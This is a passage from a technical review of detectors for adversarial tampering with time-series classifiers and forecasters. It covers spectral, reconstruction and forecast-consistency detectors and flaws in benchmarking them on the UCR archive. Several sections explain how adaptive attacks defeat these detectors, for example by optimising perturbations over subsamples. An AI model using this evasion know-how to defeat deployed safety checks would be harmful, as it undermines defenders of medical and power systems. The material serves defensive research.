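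The detector calculated eleven measures for each window of readings, including entropy, DFA, the Hurst exponent, and plain statistics such as the median and maximum. If the detector flagged a window, the system replaced it with the most recent window that had passed.

The average F1 score, which gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms, was close to 90%. The one-class SVM did significantly better than LOF, the opposite of the result in *DODEM*. The ranking may depend on the settings, because both models performed best at the edge of the range that Santana and colleagues tried, the one-class SVM at the lowest ν (0.1) and LOF at the highest contamination (0.0005). Each might have improved further outside that range. Detection performance correlated more strongly with the size of the attack (0.65) than with the choice of model (0.24).

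The next table gives the increase in forecasting error compared with clean data.

| Budget ε | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no detector | 80% | 218% | 369% | 499% |
| LSTM, one-class SVM | 78% | 56% | 60% | 113% |
| LSTM, LOF | 77% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| TCN, no detector | 227% | 128% | 711% | 962% |
| TCN, one-class SVM | 50% | 27% | 25% | 70% |
| TCN, LOF | 45% | 24% | 20% | 22% |

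Against the larger attacks, the detector removed most of the damage. Against the smallest, it barely helped the LSTM. (The study's conclusion gives 77.6% as the worst remaining increase, but its own results include the 113% above.)

LOF left a smaller error than the one-class SVM in all eight comparisons, despite its lower F1 score. It missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. False alarms do little harm in this system because each one only makes the forecast rely on slightly older readings, whereas a missed attack feeds manipulated readings into the forecast. The one-class SVM could be the better choice in a hospital, where a false alarm may send a patient for another recording.

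### Detectors trained on attacks

A defender who has examples of attacks can train on them directly. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried this on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. They also tried simple outlier detectors on the raw inputs, but many could not confidently identify outliers in so many dimensions. Time-series detectors avoid this problem by first reducing each series to a few measures.

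They began with a statistical test of whether chance could explain the difference between a suspicious group of inputs and the training data. The test measures that difference using a smooth function chosen so that its average differs as much as possible between the two. It needs no examples of attacks. For most attacks and datasets, 50 adversarial inputs were enough for the test to reject chance in all 200 repetitions. JSMA on digits, which changed about 20 pixels, required 100 inputs. An attack on a decision tree changed about one pixel and went undetected even with 500 inputs.

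The test can detect that a batch contains adversarial inputs, but it can't identify which ones they are. It is also weaker when a few adversarial inputs are mixed with many clean ones. To judge single inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an outlier class to the classifier and retrained it with every adversarial example labeled as an outlier. On digits, the retrained classifier labeled about 0.5% of clean inputs as outliers, and accuracy on clean data fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

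How well the outlier class worked on digits depended on which attack had supplied the training examples:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM, ε = 0.28 | 99.9% |
| JSMA | JSMA | 83.8% |
| JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 96.6% |
| FGSM | JSMA | 9.6% |

Training on JSMA examples generalised to FGSM examples, but not the other way round. Grosse and colleagues suspect that JSMA examples lie between the clean classes, while FGSM examples lie in a separate region farther away. A model trained only on FGSM examples would then learn to recognise that region and miss the JSMA examples.

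Even a familiar attack can succeed if the attacker recomputes it against the retrained model. On the medical data, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) trained on FGSM examples with ε = 1.0 detected only 6.7% of new examples with the same ε. A small neural network did far better, and only 0.7% of such examples still misled it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later attacks, which use optimisation to find a perturbation, defeated their approach.

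*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Time Series Classification and Its Performance Evaluation* (Teraoka and Tamura, 2021) compared three ways of training a detector on attacks. According to Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, the first classifies each series as clean or adversarial, the second has a clean and an adversarial category for each of the n classes, and the third combines the two. For a heartbeat classifier with two labels, the second would have four categories, such as "normal rhythm, tampered". These categories let the detector learn that tampering looks different in different classes, which a single boundary around all clean series can't represent. Teraoka and Tamura used the same datasets as the 2020 detector and reported higher accuracy in most cases.

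That advantage is expected when training and test attacks come from the same family. A model trained on FGSM can place its boundary where FGSM series differ from clean ones, while a one-class model has to cover deviations in every direction equally. But the performance of a model trained on known attacks is hard to predict on a new one, as the outlier class's 9.6% on JSMA shows.

A one-class model doesn't fully avoid this problem. It is trained without attacks, but its designers chose its measures with attacks in mind, and sample entropy and short-window DFA suit the jitter of FGSM and BIM. An attack without that jitter may barely change either measure. A defender can run a one-class model alongside one trained on known attacks, but their false alarms add up. If each flags 5% of clean series, together they may flag up to 10%.

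## Detectors that use the spectrum, reconstruction error or the model's own forecasts

Some detectors look for tampering by examining the signal's frequencies, by rebuilding the signal and measuring the error, or by querying the protected model several times and checking whether its outputs agree. They don't measure irregularity, fluctuation or recurrence.

### Frequencies and wavelets

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of sine waves and gives the power at each frequency. Suppose a clean series of 100 steps is a slow sine wave with a standard deviation of 1, plus sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The transform splits it into 50 frequencies. The sine wave occupies one of them, while the noise spreads a power of 0.0001 over all 50, or 0.000002 each. An attack that adds or subtracts 0.1 at random spreads a power of 0.01 over the same frequencies, or 0.0002 each.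 The attack raises the total power by only 1%, but it raises the power at 49 of the 50 frequencies about a hundredfold.

The contrast is weaker if the clean signal has sharp peaks, which already contain high frequencies, or if the attack is brief. An attacker who changes 5 of the 100 steps raises the power at those 49 frequencies only about sixfold, because the transform averages over the whole series.

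A wavelet transform also records when a fluctuation happens. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, takes neighbouring values in pairs and divides their difference by √2. In the flat stretch from the first section, the three scaled differences have sizes of 0.007, 0 and 0.007 before the attack, and 0.13, 0 and 0.13 after it. In the steep stretch, they change from 0.28 each to 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so their average stays the same. Like several earlier measures, this one works best where the signal changes little.

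*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses both transforms. For each one, a detector learns how far clean training series normally deviate after the transform, and flags a new series if its deviation exceeds a high percentile of the clean values. The system then calculates the share of an incoming dataset that each detector flagged and keeps the higher share. It treats the dataset as clean if that share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partly attacked if it is in between.

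The tests used seven attacks and six public multichannel datasets, mostly recordings of human movement. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction, was the hardest attack to detect. The table gives the higher of the two shares.

| Dataset | Clean | DeepFool | Lowest of the other six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 7.5% | 87.7% | 100% |
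| ERing | 12.2% | 100% | 100% |
| BasicMotions | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Cricket | 6.9% | 54.2% | 100% |
| NATOPS | 12.2% | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |

The system labelled five of the six clean datasets correctly, and 40 of the 42 fully attacked ones. Seven of those 40 are weak evidence of detection, because they come from BasicMotions, which the system labels as fully attacked even when it is clean. The Fourier detector flagged every clean series in that dataset and the wavelet detector flagged none, and the system uses the higher share. On NATOPS, the system hardly detected DeepFool, which raised the number of flagged series from 22 to just 28 out of 180, although it labelled the dataset partly attacked.

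Kocal and colleagues also attacked random fifths of each dataset. The system identified all 30 of these mixtures as partly attacked and estimated the attacked share correctly, to the nearest fifth, in 26.

Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. With a budget of 0.1, the wavelet detector averaged 92.7% on FGSM and the Fourier detector 83.3%. With a budget of 0.01, the averages fell to 44.0% and 57.4%. (The paper's text gives the smaller budget as 0.001 in places.)

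The main results of *ReLATE+* concern a later stage, in which the system picks a classifier that has held up well on similar data. The reported reduction of about 78% in computation comes from this stage and does not measure how well the system detects tampering.

A system that judges whole datasets can also miss an attack that alters only a few series. In UWaveGestureLibrary, the detector flags 7.5% of clean series. If an attacker altered 5% of the series and the detector flagged all of them, the flagged share would rise to only about 12%, and the system would still call the dataset clean.

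### Rebuilding the signal

An autoencoder compresses a series into a short code and rebuilds the series from that code. After training on clean signals, it should rebuild clean signals well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score of a series x with T values is its mean squared reconstruction error,

e(x) = (1/T) · Σ (x(t) − x̂(t))²

where x̂ is the rebuilt series. The detector flags x if e(x) exceeds a threshold, which the defender can set from clean series as for any other one-class model. Kocal and colleagues describe one such detector, RADAR, which combines the reconstruction error of a recurrent autoencoder with an estimate of its uncertainty.

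A linear autoencoder shows how much of an attack ends up in the reconstruction error. Suppose it compresses 100 values into a code of 5. A perturbation of ±0.1 with random signs has a power of 0.01. On average, the autoencoder reproduces 5% of that power, and the other 95% adds 0.0095 to the error. This raises the error about tenfold if clean series have an error of 0.001, but only by about a quarter if they are hard to rebuild and have an error of 0.04.

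Small perturbations can go unnoticed for several reasons. The added error shrinks with the square of the budget, so a perturbation of ±0.01 adds only 0.000095, less than a tenth of the lower clean error. An autoencoder with a longer code also reproduces more of the perturbation, and with a code of 50 values it would reproduce half of the perturbation's power. The attacker can also choose a change that looks like ordinary variation. If an autoencoder has learned to rebuild heartbeats of different heights, it will also rebuild a beat the attacker has made slightly taller, and the error will hardly change.

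Autoencoders can also reconstruct clean signals poorly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, used an autoencoder to clean speech recordings before a network transcribed them. On untampered recordings from one collection, the autoencoder raised the share of wrong words from 27.5% to 57.6%. The experiment tested purification rather than detection, but a detector built on an autoencoder that damages clean speech this much would need a high threshold to avoid flagging clean recordings.

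### How *DODEM* uses an autoencoder

*DODEM*, the defence for industrial sensors, also trains an autoencoder on clean data, but it uses the values in the network's last hidden layer instead of the reconstruction error. These values make up 25 of the 37 features that it passes to its one-class model. Another eight are plain statistics, such as the minimum and the median.

The network has two stages. The first turns 20 inputs into 50 hidden values and back into 20, and the second compresses those 50 values to 25. A network with more hidden values than inputs could simply copy its input. To prevent this, *DODEM* uses denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild the original data from copies with noise added or some values blanked out.

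Training the network to remove noise should help a detector that uses reconstruction error. If the network turns a tampered series back into something close to the clean one, the difference between input and output contains the perturbation. But *DODEM* uses the hidden layer's values, and the same training could make detection harder there, because a network that has learned to ignore small disturbances may give clean and tampered inputs nearly the same hidden values.

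The published detection scores are not enough to settle this, because they are for all the features combined and only for FGSM attacks. The paper uses BIM and MIM only to test the complete defence, in which the detector selects either a standard model or an adversarially trained one.

### Checking for consistent transcripts

A third kind of detector checks whether the protected model gives consistent answers to different parts of the same input. Yang and colleagues' main proposal, the temporal-dependency test for speech recognition, is an early example. It transcribes the first half of a recording on its own, then compares the result with the start of the full recording's transcript. The score is the share of words that differ.

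In one example, the full transcript of a clean recording was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and transcribing only the first half gave "then good bye said the raps". After an attack, the full recording was transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", but the first half gave "thes on adequate". The attacker had computed the perturbation for the whole recording, and its first half alone did not produce the first half of the target phrase.

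On two speech collections, the test reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial recording scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Yang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to beat the test. The most effective one tried to produce the intended transcript for both the full recording and its first half. It lowered the AUC to 0.61 when the detector also used the first half, but the AUC was 0.96 when the detector used the first two thirds. Yang and colleagues concluded that a detector resists such attacks if it picks the length at random.

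*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. The attacks by Yang and colleagues had no limit on how far they could distort the recording, so they should eventually have succeeded every time, and their failures pointed to a problem with the attacks. The new attack minimised a similar combined loss:

L(f(x′), target) + L(f(x′ₚ), start of target)

Here x′ₚ is the opening part of the altered recording. The attack used the first quarter, half and three quarters at once, so that it would also fool a detector that chose the length at random. It produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The largest change to the waveform had a median of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no detector. *WaveGuard* (2021), a later study of defences for speech recognition, also reports that the temporal-dependency test is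 ineffective.

### Checking for consistent forecasts

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* applies a similar idea to energy forecasting. Its detector, ILID, protects time-series foundation models, large networks that learn from many kinds of series and can then forecast new ones with little or no retraining. These models accept inputs of different lengths, so a detector can feed them a shortened series. ILID works in four steps.

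1. Split the input into shorter subsamples. From 480 hourly readings, for example, take the odd-numbered readings as one subsample and the even-numbered ones as another. Taking every third reading gives three subsamples of 160, and taking every fourth gives four of 120.
2. Ask the model for a forecast from each subsample.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between each pair of forecasts and average the results. The correlation is 1 if two forecasts rise and fall together exactly.
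4. Flag the input if the average falls below a threshold.

The reasoning is that the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings of a clean series follow the same trend and should lead to similar forecasts. If an attacker has tuned a perturbation to all 480 readings rather than to either half, the two forecasts should disagree.

The defender sets the threshold from clean data and a chosen false-alarm rate, either by fitting a bell curve to the clean similarities and taking the matching percentile, or by sorting them and counting up from the lowest. In the main experiments, the threshold was the second-lowest clean value. For one dataset with 66 clean series, this was 0.915. One series fell below it, so the nominal false-alarm rate was 1 in 66, or 1.5%. The expected rate for new clean series is higher, at 2 in 67, or 3%.

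The paper tests three forecasting models. TimeGPT is a commercial model available only through a paid interface, TimesFM is an openly available model from Google, and TimeLLM adapts a language model trained on text. The datasets cover transformer oil temperature in China (ETTh2), electricity use in northern Illinois (NI) and electricity use in Romania (Consumption). The attack estimates gradients by querying the model, without access to its weights. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. For TimeGPT, both rates are ranges over three subsample lengths.

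| Dataset | TimeGPT | TimesFM | TimeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 97.0–100%, 0–4.5% | 98.1%, 2.9% | 91.3%, 7.2% |
| NI | 95.5–99.3%, 0.7–5.2% | 99.0%, 3.9% | 99.1%, 3.5% |
| Consumption | 92.7–96.3%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 98.0%, 1.0% |

White-box attacks, which the paper tests only on TimesFM with the NI data, did more damage to the forecasts than the black-box attack but were no harder to detect. PGD cut R², the share of the variation that the forecast explains, from 77.4% to 16.1%, whereas the black-box attack cut it to 59.0%. ILID detected all the FGSM and BIM series and 99% of the PGD series. The white-box attackers had the forecaster's weights but still ignored the detector.

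Some of the attacks that ILID missed were harmless. Across three combinations of model and dataset, 7 of 24 missed series (about 30%) led to forecasts no worse than those for the clean originals, according to the text, though the accompanying table lists only 21 missed series. Other missed attacks did serious damage, including one that tripled the average forecasting error. The harmless misses don't by themselves justify crediting ILID with a higher detection rate, because some of the attacks it caught may have been harmless too.

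Pearson correlation measures the similarity of two forecasts without regard to their overall levels, so the forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 20, 22, 24 have a correlation of 1. An attack that pushed one forecast up and the other down by a constant amount would leave the score unchanged. Measures based on the distance between forecasts would detect this, and in one comparison they raised the detection rate from 93.2% to 99.0% with no false alarms. Neither kind of measure would detect an attack that raised every forecast by the same amount, even though a steady overestimate of demand could be expensive.

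### How strong was ILID's adaptive test?

The paper's adaptive test uses an attack that changes only 40% of the time steps, to undermine ILID's assumption that an attacker tunes the perturbation to the whole series. ILID detected 99.0% of these series and 98.1% of those from the ordinary attack under the same settings, with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% in both cases. The suggested explanation is that the sparse attack needs larger changes at the steps it alters, so subsamples containing different altered steps differ more.

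This was a weak test, because the attack was not designed to make the forecasts agree. A stronger attacker would do what worked against the speech detector and search for one perturbation that produces the same wrong forecast from the full series and from every subsample. The attacker could compute the gradients directly for TimesFM, but would have to estimate them from many more queries for TimeGPT. The published results don't establish how large a perturbation this would take.

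The paper relies on randomness to make such an attack difficult. The defender can vary the subsample length and average any selection of the similarity scores. Four subsamples give six pairwise scores and therefore 63 possible selections, but an attacker who makes all four forecasts agree passes with every selection. Varying the subsample length is a greater obstacle, although the speech attack dealt with random lengths by preparing for three of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless the defence depends on it in a principled way.

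### Using a forecast to check the readings

A foundation model can also serve as a detector for readings from a physical system. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether TimesFM can back up a primary detector that relies on a model of the system. TimesFM forecasts the next values and their variance, which together give a range to compare with the actual readings. It needs no knowledge of the system and no retraining, and it is meant to catch attacks designed to evade the primary detector. However, it forecasts each channel separately, so it would miss cases where two channels each look normal but no longer move together.

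### Cost, access and the traces each detector needs

The table compares these detectors with the measures from earlier sections.

| Signal | Extra work per input | Access to the protected model | What the attack has to leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, DFA and recurrence | Statistics of the series or its plot | None | Jitter or fine texture |
| Fourier and wavelet scores | Two transforms | None | Unusual power at some frequency or time |
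| Reconstruction error | One pass through an autoencoder | None | A change that the autoencoder can't rebuild |
| Agreement between forecasts | Usually two to four more forecasts | Queries only | Different effects on different subsamples |

The spectrum takes the least computation of the three newer signals. The work in a fast Fourier transform grows roughly as T · log₂ T, where T is the number of time steps. For a heartbeat recording of 9,000 steps, that is about 118,000, compared with the 81 million entries in its recurrence plot. An autoencoder has to be large enough to rebuild the signal, and it must be trained on clean data before it can be used.

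ILID needs no training, but it multiplies the number of queries. The TimeGPT plan used in the experiments cost $99 a month for 10,000 queries. A site that needs a forecast every hour uses about 720 queries a month without ILID, so the plan would cover 13 sites. With three subsamples, ILID takes four queries per forecast instead of one, so the plan would cover three sites.

Delay can matter more than money in electricity networks, where *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works with a limit of 16 milliseconds for control messages. Its system reuses the split into odd and even readings, but only for inputs that still look suspicious after an initial check and a second check on a smoothed copy. Unlike ILID, it also repairs the inputs it rejects. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst on the hardware tested.

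A detector that queries the protected model with shortened inputs works only if the model accepts them, which rules out many classifiers. The series also has to be long enough to divide. Splitting a 100-step UCR series into four subsamples would leave 25 steps in each. Yang and colleagues left one-second voice commands out of their test because such short recordings have little temporal structure to check.

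In return, ILID depends less on the shape of the perturbation. A smooth perturbation might barely change the entropy and the high frequencies but still produce different forecasts from different subsamples. ILID does rely on the attacker having optimised only for the full series. The standard attacks in its tests did so, but an informed attacker could easily optimise for subsamples too.

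## How detectors are tested on public archives

Many of the results in the earlier sections come from one public collection of time series, and several come from the same attacked copies of it. This makes detectors easy to compare, but any quirk of the collection or of the attacks affects every result that uses it.

### The UCR archive

In the 1990s, most papers on time-series methods reported tests on a single artificial dataset that the researchers had made themselves. Eamonn Keogh and a colleague started the UCR archive in 2002 to give researchers common data. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) describes the archive's growth from 16 datasets to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. Each dataset has fixed training and test sets, and every series has a class label. The subjects include heartbeats, electricity use, engine noise, hand gestures and the brightness of stars.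 In the 2015 edition, the series range from 24 to 2,709 steps long.

Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets to their sources and found 49 whose values are ordered by something other than time, such as wavelength in a food spectrum or position along the outline of a leaf. Another eight are synthetic. Spectra and outlines tend to be smooth, so the jitter added by a simple attack stands out in them.

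The older datasets come scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.1 is always a tenth of a standard deviation. Dau and colleagues left some of the 2018 additions in their original units. If a blood pressure trace had readings around 100, a change of 0.1 would be a thousandth of the reading, and the attack would probably be invisible and harmless. A tester who uses the 2018 edition has to rescale such series so that a budget means the same thing for every dataset.

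### One set of attacked copies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues trained a residual network on each of the 85 datasets and altered every test series with FGSM and BIM. They set the budget at 0.1, following earlier work on images, and ran BIM for ten steps of 0.05. FGSM lowered the networks' accuracy by an average of 43.2 percentage points, and BIM by 56.9. On a dataset for distinguishing Spanish from French dry-cured ham, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%.

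The altered series also lowered the accuracy of a second network, which the attacks had never used, by 38.2 points for FGSM and 42.8 for BIM. BIM's lead over FGSM shrank from about 14 points to about 5 on the second network, which suggests that much of its advantage was specific to the first.

Short series were hard to attack because the attacker has fewer values to change. The dataset with the shortest series, each with 24 readings of Italian electricity demand, ranked second among the datasets that best resisted both attacks. One example from it needed a budget of 0.3. Three of the archive's simulated datasets were also among the six most resistant.

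Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published their altered series, and later researchers used them to test detectors. These include the 2020 entropy-and-fluctuation detector, the recurrence detector and the supervised detectors of Teraoka and Tamura. Sharing the altered series saves work and makes comparisons fairer, but the series all come from one type of network, one perturbation budget and two closely related attacks. A designer who tries several measures and keeps the one that scores best on these series has fitted the detector to them.

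The precision of the stored data can also affect results. Dau and colleagues report that a researcher's accuracies for a standard method differed from theirs by up to 6% on some datasets. The method involved no randomness, but their data had six decimal places and the researcher's had eight. A tester should therefore store clean and attacked series with the same precision, or a detector could tell them apart by the rounding alone. There is no sign that the published copies have this flaw, but it is easy to check.

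### Whether failed attacks count

Here, an altered series counts as adversarial only if it causes the classifier to make an error. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered every series in the test set and released them all, including those on which the attack failed. They also computed the attacks without using the true labels, so an attack on a series that the network had already mislabelled could have corrected the mistake by pushing the series away from the wrong label.

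If such corrections were rare, only about 43% of the FGSM copies in an average dataset turned a correct label into a wrong one. A detector that flags 90 of 100 FGSM copies could then have caught anywhere from 33 of the 43 successful attacks (77%) to all 43, depending on how many of the ten copies it missed were successful.

Two further figures would settle the matter: the detection rate on successful attacks alone, and the share of all attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The second matters because an attacker gains nothing from the other attempts. Both figures depend on the classifier, so a tester protecting a different network has to check again whether each copy fools that network.

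### The arithmetic of test mixes

Most papers on these copies report accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked series. If p is the attacked share of the mixture, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = p · D + (1 − p) · (1 − F)

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar used the same three mixtures as the tests of the 2020 detector. Half the inputs were attacked in two of the mixtures, and two-thirds in the third. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical detectors and also includes a more realistic stream, in which one input in 1,000 is attacked.

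| Detector | D | F | Half attacked | Two-thirds attacked | 1 in 1,000 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 0.1% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% | 99.9% |
| Catches every attack | 100% | 10% | 95% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Cautious | 60% | 1% | 79.5% | 73.0% | 99.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on an even mixture, and flagging everything gives 67% on the third mixture. On that third mixture, a detector that catches every attack but also flags a tenth of clean series scores 96.7%, close to the 97% that the 2020 detector reached on its best dataset. The cautious detector scores far lower than this one on both test mixtures but higher on the realistic stream, where a detector that never flags anything scores highest.

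The accuracy expected by chance also depends on the mixture. A detector that can't distinguish tampered series from clean ones and flags a tenth of everything scores 50% on an even mixture but only 36.7% on the third. An accuracy of 60% on the third could therefore show that the measures carry some information, even though it may look barely better than guessing or worse than flagging everything. Balanced accuracy, the average of D and 1 − F, doesn't depend on the mixture, and a detector that ignores its input always scores 50%.

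### When attacks are rare

Suppose, as in the first section, that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. With a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, 100,000 inputs produce 97 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. A hospital that takes 200 heartbeat recordings a day would get about 20 false alarms a day and a real one about every five days.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because three more real alarms disappear among ten thousand. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

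| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

A test report should therefore give the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. It should also plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds, so that readers can choose a threshold for their own use. The area under this curve (AUC) is a poor substitute because it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. For example, one detector might catch half of all attacks with no false alarms but score the other half no differently from clean series. Another detector's detection rate might rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% as its false-alarm rate rises from 0% to 50%. Both have an AUC of 0.75, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches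 about half of the attacks and the second catches 2%.

Most UCR datasets are too small to measure such low rates. One dataset of beef spectra has 30 test series. If a detector raises no alarm on 30 clean series, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean series without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Pooling datasets provides more series, but the pooled rate can be low even if the detector flags nearly everything in one of them.

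The median training set in the commonly used univariate datasets has just 217 series, according to Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) in *MONSTER*. Their own repository is larger, with 29 datasets of between 10,299 and 59 million series each, on subjects including whale calls, satellite images, brain recordings and road traffic. They also question averaging results over unrelated subjects, since someone who works with brain recordings wants a method that does well on brain recordings. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) lists further alternatives, including 30 newer univariate datasets that researchers introduced to reduce reliance on the UCR archive. A tester would have to compute attacks for all of these, because the published attacked copies cover only the 85 older datasets.

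### A re-run on three kinds of network

Kim and colleagues went beyond the published copies. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM on each dataset, then attacked each network separately with FGSM and BIM, using a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps for BIM. Their detector is a support vector machine that uses sample entropy and DFA. The table gives its average accuracy over 55 datasets, which they call the detection rate.

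| Network under attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.78 |

(The paper's text gives the overall averages once as 0.83 and 0.79, and later as 0.86 and 0.82. The second pair agrees with the table.)

The averages conceal a wide spread, both between datasets and between networks. These are the accuracies against BIM on seven of the datasets:

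| Dataset | Fully connected | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil (food spectra) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Trace (plant instruments) | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| InsectEPGSmallTrain (insect feeding) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances (electricity) | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Computers (electricity) | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| PigArtPressure (blood pressure) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

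On the Computers dataset, entropy and fluctuation detect tampering well when the attack targets the fully connected network, but do little better than guessing when it targets either of the other networks, even though the clean signals are the same. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the published copies, because they all come from residual networks.

Accuracy also tended to be higher on spectra and object outlines than on signals recorded over time. Accuracy against BIM on the LSTM was 0.95 or higher on 13 datasets, 11 of which contain food spectra or outlines of objects such as fish, cars and finger bones. It was below 0.60 on another 11 datasets, nine of which contain signals recorded over time, including three sets of heartbeats. Two sets of fetal heart recordings were exceptions, with accuracy above 0.90. But much of the high average comes from data that no sensor recorded over time,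 and the results for heartbeats and appliances are closer to what a hospital or an electricity company could expect.

Two features of the experiment make the averages higher than should be expected from an outlier detector. First, the support vector machine was trained on attacked series as well as clean ones. Second, Kim and colleagues list only datasets on which detection beat chance, 55 of the 128 in the edition of the archive they cite. If they tried all the others and scored 0.50 on each, the averages over the whole archive would run from 0.62 to 0.66. This estimate is pessimistic, because they may have left some datasets out for other reasons.

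Researchers can make a weak method look good by choosing which datasets to test it on. Dau and colleagues showed this with a method that discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others. It beat the standard comparison on all 20 datasets they selected, but across all 85 it won 19 times, and on one dataset its accuracy was 23 points worse. They advise researchers to test on every dataset or explain why not, to tune settings only on training data, and to check that results get worse when the supposedly helpful part of a method is removed.

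They also point out that a method that works on some datasets is useful only if one can tell in advance which ones. A defender could check a tampering detector by attacking copies of the training series and counting how many it flags. This would have given some warning about PigArtPressure, at least for the kinds of attack the defender thought to try.

### Clean test data that the detector has already seen

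The false-alarm rate is only meaningful if the clean test series are new to the detector. Swelam and colleagues found 17 datasets in which at least one test series is identical to a training series. In PowerCons, a set of household power readings, 67 of the 180 test series are duplicates of this kind. Suppose a one-class model flags 10% of the series it trained on and 25% of new ones. Its measured false-alarm rate on PowerCons would be about 19% instead of 25%.

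Swelam and colleagues judged that another 24 datasets split training and test data in a way that breaks the separation the task requires, for instance by putting the same people in both sets when the test is meant for new people. They lacked the information to check 65 datasets, so the total of 41 flawed datasets is a minimum.

A train/test split that is valid for classification can be wrong for testing a detector. The three pig datasets come from a study of whether vital signs reveal internal bleeding, but the archive uses the recordings for a different task, identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace. Every pig therefore has to appear in both the training and test data, so a normality model's false-alarm rate on these datasets doesn't measure how often it would raise false alarms on a new pig. The difference could be measured with the archive's two versions of a set of wrist gestures.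 One has the same four people in both parts, and the other trains on two people and tests on the other two. The second version is harder for classifiers, and a detector's false-alarm rate may well be higher on it too.

Every UCR series also comes already cut to size, and often aligned with the others. In one dataset that Dau and colleagues describe, every series shows a cricket umpire making one of 12 hand signals. In a real match, the umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of the time. A normality model trained on the 12 signals could treat all of that time as an outlier.

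### Critical difference diagrams

Comparisons over many datasets often appear as a critical difference diagram. The tester ranks the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. The diagram places each method on a number line at its average rank, and a thick bar joins methods whose differences are not statistically significant.

Dau and colleagues recommend testing in two stages. The Friedman test checks whether the methods' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each pair of methods. It ranks the differences in accuracy across all datasets by size, then adds up the ranks in each method's favour. More comparisons raise the chance of a false finding, so the Holm correction makes the thresholds stricter. With three comparisons at the 5% level, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.7%, the next below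 2.5% and the last below 5%.

A made-up example shows what the average rank leaves out.

| Dataset | Detector A | Detector B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| *Average accuracy* | *0.63* | *0.73* | *0.50* |
| *Average rank* | *1.25* | *1.75* | *3.00* |

Detector A comes first on the diagram, although B is far more accurate on average. The Wilcoxon test weights each difference by its rank in size, so B's lead of 0.40 on dataset 4 gets a rank of 4, while A's three leads of 0.01 tie at a rank of 2 each. The ranks add up to 6 for A and 4 for B, which favours A.

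The Friedman test needs at least three methods, which is why Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar added random guessing to their comparison of two detectors. That makes the first stage very easy to pass. For three methods with average ranks R₁, R₂ and R₃ on N datasets, the test statistic is

N · (R₁² + R₂² + R₃² − 12)

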